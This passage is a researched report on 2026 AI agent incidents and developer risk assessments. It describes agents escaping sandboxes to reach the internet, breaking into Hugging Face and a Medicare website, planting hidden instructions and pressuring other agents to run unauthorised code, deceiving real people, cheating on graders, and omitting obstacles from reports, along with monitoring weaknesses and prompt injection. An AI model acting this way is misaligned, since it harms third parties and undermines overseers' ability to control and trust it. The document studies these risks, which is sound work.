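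OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Work resumed on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In its written safety argument, the company had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the incident exposed a gap in its controls.

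After the summer's incidents, OpenAI knew that its agents might look for a way onto the internet, so the attempt was hardly surprising. It had not foreseen that an agent would get through the network or that the shutdown would fail.

### Agents that obey hidden instructions

An attacker can make an agent act against its user by hiding instructions in text the agent will read, as in the earlier example of the email assistant. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Anthropic lists it among the methods of opportunistic criminals.

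An attacker who plants instructions in text that an agent will read needs no account with the AI company, because the victim supplies the agent and its permissions. Vetting customers therefore does little to prevent these attacks. Making the model more reliable helps, because an agent that always distinguished its user's instructions from the text it was reading would be immune. But occasional mistakes are enough for the attack to succeed, because the attacker can put the same text in front of many agents.

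The attacker can also be another agent. During AISI's tests, the Mythos 5 agent tried to plant hidden instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might follow them. OpenAI found that the agents in the Hugging Face case did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. No person intended harm in either case, although one agent was manipulating another much as a criminal would.

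### Similar abilities with and without an attacker

| Case | Did a person intend harm? | Did the developer or tester know of the abilities? | Did anyone foresee the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked spying, 2025 | Yes | Mostly, but this much autonomy was new | Broadly; Claude had safeguards, but the attackers deceived it |
| Russian-linked spying, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, Anthropic had documented the pattern in 2025 |
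| Medicare website, June 2026 | No | Probably | No |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | Partly; OpenAI was still measuring them | Some staff had seen earlier signs |
| AISI's tests, July 2026 | No | Hacking, yes; deceiving real people, less so | No |
| Internet access in training, September 2026 | No | Yes | The attempt, yes; the failure of the controls, no |
| Hidden instructions | Usually | Yes | The general danger, but not which text will work |

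The same abilities appear in incidents whether or not a person intended harm. Criminals searched 1.8 million phone apps for credentials that developers had left inside, and OpenAI's agents found 14 usable Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Russian-linked spies sent deceptive emails, and the agent in AISI's test invented people. Attackers set up teams of agents to divide the work, as the agents on OpenAI's message board began to do among themselves. An attacker who uses hidden instructions can use whatever abilities the victim's agent has, and reading and sending email may be enough for an attack.

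In most of these cases, the developer or tester already knew roughly what the model could do. They were surprised that it used those abilities on a real target without being told to, which capability tests alone could not have predicted.

These cases also suggest that some safeguards can reduce harm from unforeseen behaviour as well as from misuse, whereas the earlier calculation of annual harm assumed that stronger safeguards reduced only misuse. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. A filter that looks for hacking can stop it whether a person or a model started it, whereas an identity check works only against people. However, OpenAI reached its conclusion after the event, and the September case shows that detecting a problem does not always stop it.

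The two kinds of incident involved different models, however. Attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. The break-ins that involved no attacker were mostly by unreleased models or models with their safeguards off. Misuse has so far depended heavily on which models people can get and how well the safeguards work, while the most serious unforeseen behaviour came from highly capable models inside laboratories. Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, though, so skilled attackers may have used the stronger models undetected.

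### Missing totals and selective disclosure

Anthropic (2026) studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This count does not show how common misuse is, because it excludes attackers Anthropic never caught and is given without the total number of accounts. Anthropic also says that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse", so they are good evidence of what attackers can do with Claude but not of what attackers usually do.

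OpenAI's 19 cases have the same problem. Nineteen cases in a billion runs would be about one in 53 million, but most runs may have given the agent no chance to misbehave, and the search may have missed cases. Victims do not always notice either, and Australian officials evidently learned of the Medicare break-in from OpenAI's email. The cases are concentrated in May and June, possibly because later models behaved better, because OpenAI had closed the routes used in the earlier cases, or because it had searched those two months more thoroughly.

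Incident counts also depend on what people choose to report. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki from mid-May onwards, but the company did not disclose this until Reuters reported it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said this was because the case was similar to ones it had already shared. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

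Outside reviews can have gaps for the same reason. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate only the events of July 7 to 13 in the Hugging Face break-in. The warnings in May and June fell outside that period.

Comparisons between companies are especially misleading, because a company that published less would appear to have better-behaved models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. All of the Anthropic cases came from the detailed reports the company publishes with its models.

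The totals also depend on how an incident is defined. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. AISI's case qualifies under that definition, but a register of actual damage might exclude it.

### Disagreements about the cause

Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, Australian officials confirmed the weakness in the Medicare website, and AISI is a government body that does not sell AI products. This evidence from outside the companies is hard to reconcile with the suspicion among some commentators, reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products.

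ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies mostly blamed operational mistakes and tasks that were too hard or impossible. OpenAI has some evidence for this. Before the break-in, its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. AISI also found that faulty instructions had sometimes led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. But some of its agents broke out of the task's limits even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

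The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio puts more of the blame on training. In a September essay that Forlini quotes, he argues that automated graders had rewarded successful cheating because they could not detect it, which made the model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI's investigation partly supports this. It found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced it. The figures on unsolved tasks are consistent with either explanation, since a model that had learned to cheat would also cheat most where honest work failed.

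The main cause of the behaviour affects whether developers can correct it without making agents less capable. If the main cause was faulty rewards, better grading could make agents more honest without reducing their skills. Persistence would be harder to correct, because it also makes agents useful for long tasks, including attacks that a person orders. OpenAI lists both among the causes, along with unauthorised communication and agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals, but its account does not show how much each contributed.

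AISI is also unsure when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and how far they believed the test was fictional. An agent that believed the maintainer was fictional would have been mistaken about its situation, while one that knew the maintainer was real would have been willing to deceive a person to finish its task. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep records and give them to investigators on request. Such records might help distinguish these cases, although an agent's written reasoning may not fully reveal what it believed.

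## Developers' risk reports and what outside reviewers made of them

Developers have to judge whether a model is safe enough to keep training, use or release, and no single test can settle that. Some now publish risk reports that combine tests of a model's capabilities and behavior with evidence about its safeguards. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, and in 2026 it repeatedly agreed with the company's conclusions but found fault with the arguments for them.

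### Three arguments that a model is safe enough

Engineers in fields such as aviation use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for frontier AI typically rely on one or more of three arguments: that the model lacks the capabilities to do a given harm (inability), that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt it (alignment).

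An inability argument covers both misuse and a model's own misconduct. A model that can't find security flaws is of no use to an intruder, and it can't break into a network on its own initiative either. Once a model can find such flaws, the developer needs separate evidence about each risk.

| Argument | Evidence about misuse | Evidence about the model's own misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot do the harm | Capability tests with thorough elicitation | The same tests |
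| Safeguards would stop the harm | How often jailbreaks and stolen accounts succeed | How often agents escape their restrictions or avoid monitoring |
| It will not try | How often it refuses harmful requests | What it does when it has a chance to do harm unasked |

Good results on misuse offer little reassurance about unpredictability, and vice versa, because the remedies mostly differ. Developers of open-weight models can hardly cite safeguards or refusals as protection against misuse, because users can remove the safeguards and train the model not to refuse.

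### Anthropic's case on misalignment

Anthropic's safety policy at first dealt mainly with human misuse. In October 2025 the company published a trial assessment of misalignment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report put the risk of the models' own misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised that rating to "low". The 186-page report covers models that existed on July 15. The most capable were Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which only Anthropic's staff could use.

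The company considered eight routes to catastrophe, among them sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code to help later models, copying the model's own weights to outside computers and undermining decisions in governments. It then divided misalignment into three kinds, according to whether there was already reason to think it existed and whether it would appear across many situations or only in particular ones. For each kind,

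expected harm = P(misalignment) × (average harm if it exists) × (share of the harm not prevented)

| Kind of misalignment | Chance and harm | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

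Much of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them. The evidence for this claim is that the models did badly in tests of their ability to reason without writing the reasoning down, leave things out of their written reasoning, and disguise their actions.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden tendency, and that Anthropic's checks would detect it 90% of the time. If the checks find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. But if the model could hide the tendency well enough that the checks would detect it only 20% of the time, the chance would fall only to about 8%. Anthropic's argument that its models will not try to cause a catastrophe therefore depends partly on their being unable to hide such a tendency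 from its checks.

Models can also recognise some tests. This weakens evidence about propensity more than evidence of demonstrated capability, because a model that recognises a test can behave well during it but cannot complete a task beyond its abilities.

### Objections to the case

Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to do serious harm, that many of these would take place where the company monitors its models, and that staff would catch at least one. If monitoring had a 50% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of five. That chance would be much lower if every attempt used the same blind spot.

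In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice. In one of the company's evaluations, Claude had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. This is strong evidence against the monitoring the company had at the time of those tests, but weaker evidence against its monitoring of everyday work by staff, which is a different system.

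Mowshowitz also objects to the definition of misalignment, which excludes honest mistakes. Much of the damage in OpenAI's incidents was a side effect of agents pursuing their tasks, and none of Anthropic's eight routes describes such damage very well. The rating therefore covers only part of what this field calls unforeseen behaviour, and it does not address run-to-run variation.

Anthropic acknowledges some of these doubts. Its claims, taken at face value, would have supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. The Hugging Face break-in had made it less confident that severe misalignment would appear only in models deliberately trained to have it. It had also not yet examined the records of AISI's July incident involving Mythos 5.

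### Why METR agreed

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view on October 20. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

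In their fairly light review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models. Their review is therefore better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument than about the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

A low rating that depends mainly on limited capability may not hold for the next model. On a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

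Testers are also finding it harder to show what a model cannot do. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the results fitted the existing trend and Anthropic had shared a little more evidence. This judgement is reasonable, but observed failures would have supported it more strongly.

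### Agreement without much evidence

METR had reached a similar conclusion in May about a different risk, that a model might automate research and development. Anthropic had rated this risk as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, relying partly on a survey of its staff. In its original review, METR (2026) criticised the size of the sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

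METR had far more access when it reviewed the August report, including to a private version and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, again accepts that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Companies' obligations when a model crosses a threshold have also become less clear. In its August report, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz expects any leading company to revise a threshold if a model crosses it and seems harmless. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), faults Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk, regardless of what its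 competitors do. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

"Low" has no agreed meaning either. Every company that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Anthropic and METR could both call a risk low while one means 1% and the other 0.01%.

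Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying such claims, because companies state them too loosely for anyone to prove or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, would prefer outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may show only that the model learned in training to do well on them. Measurement of misuse is more advanced, since a tester can at least check whether a model got into a network.

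### Misuse in Anthropic's report

Anthropic rated the danger of chemical and biological weapons separately from misalignment. Its rating for weapons of existing kinds also rose, though no higher than "low". A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), attributes the rise to a gap, unnoticed for eleven months, in a classifier (an automated filter for dangerous content).

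The two ratings therefore rose for different reasons. A filter can have a gap without any change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, and fixing the filter would not resolve Anthropic's doubts about hidden misalignment.

The August report does not rate misuse as a whole. It does not list cyberattacks among the main dangers, which Mowshowitz finds odd. Anthropic's own investigators have documented cyberattacks in more detail than any other form of misuse. For new kinds of biological weapon, the revised threshold depends only on whether a model could replace scarce human experts. Mowshowitz accepts this as the most important route to such weapons but worries about ignoring the others.

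### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company organises its safeguards around three stages of a model's life. A model has to pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Main safeguards | Property they mostly address |
|---|---|---|
| Research, including training | Isolated computing environments without live internet access | Unforeseen behaviour |
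| Use by OpenAI's staff | Alignment tests and close monitoring | Unforeseen behaviour |
| Release | Protection against misuse and misalignment at scale | Misuse potential and unforeseen behaviour |

OpenAI names misuse only at the third stage. This makes sense because outsiders normally cannot use a model before its release, but the model can misbehave as soon as it has tools.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes two ways of stopping a model in research. If monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a halt, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds. A fast manual stop would help if the automatic shutdown failed, as it did in September, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order.

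OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. These models are probably better than people at finding some weaknesses. But the results are reassuring only if the models search as well as they can and report everything they find, so this control argument depends partly on an alignment argument.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power it needed.

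OpenAI wants structured safety documents to be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems develop new complexities at each level of capability. Unforeseen capabilities are therefore an obstacle to safety cases, since a developer cannot rule out, contain or test for an ability it has not thought of.

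### A model rated "Critical"

OpenAI rates the cyberattack capability of both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", its top level, so it can no longer argue that they are safe because they lack the ability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model rated "High", and also during development for one rated "Critical", even if the company never plans to release it. A rating based on capability alone therefore triggers precautions against both misuse by outsiders and harmful actions by the model itself.

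When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it reported that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, greatly reduced these omissions.

Successful attacks on AISI's Zero Energy network became much cheaper between the same two models, while most measures of conduct hardly changed. A developer could not have inferred either result from the other, though one pair of models cannot establish a general rule. The Codex instructions also suggest that conduct can change separately from hacking skill, since they made the model more honest about obstacles without any retraining that might have altered that skill.

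### Reviewing a model before its release

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 12, 2026) warns that AI capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. AISI is especially concerned that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. It plans to work with companies on better practices and is not trying to impose requirements.

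Risks that arise before release are harder for outsiders to examine. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a released model, and AISI can test one for hacking skills, but only the developer can show what an unreleased agent did during training or when staff used it in their daily work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a first attempt to assess the risk from agents that AI companies use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Companies' own checks are often limited at this stage too. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on involving internal auditors. Outside reviewers can therefore learn a good deal about misuse potential without the developer's help, but they need its cooperation to learn how its most capable models behave before release.
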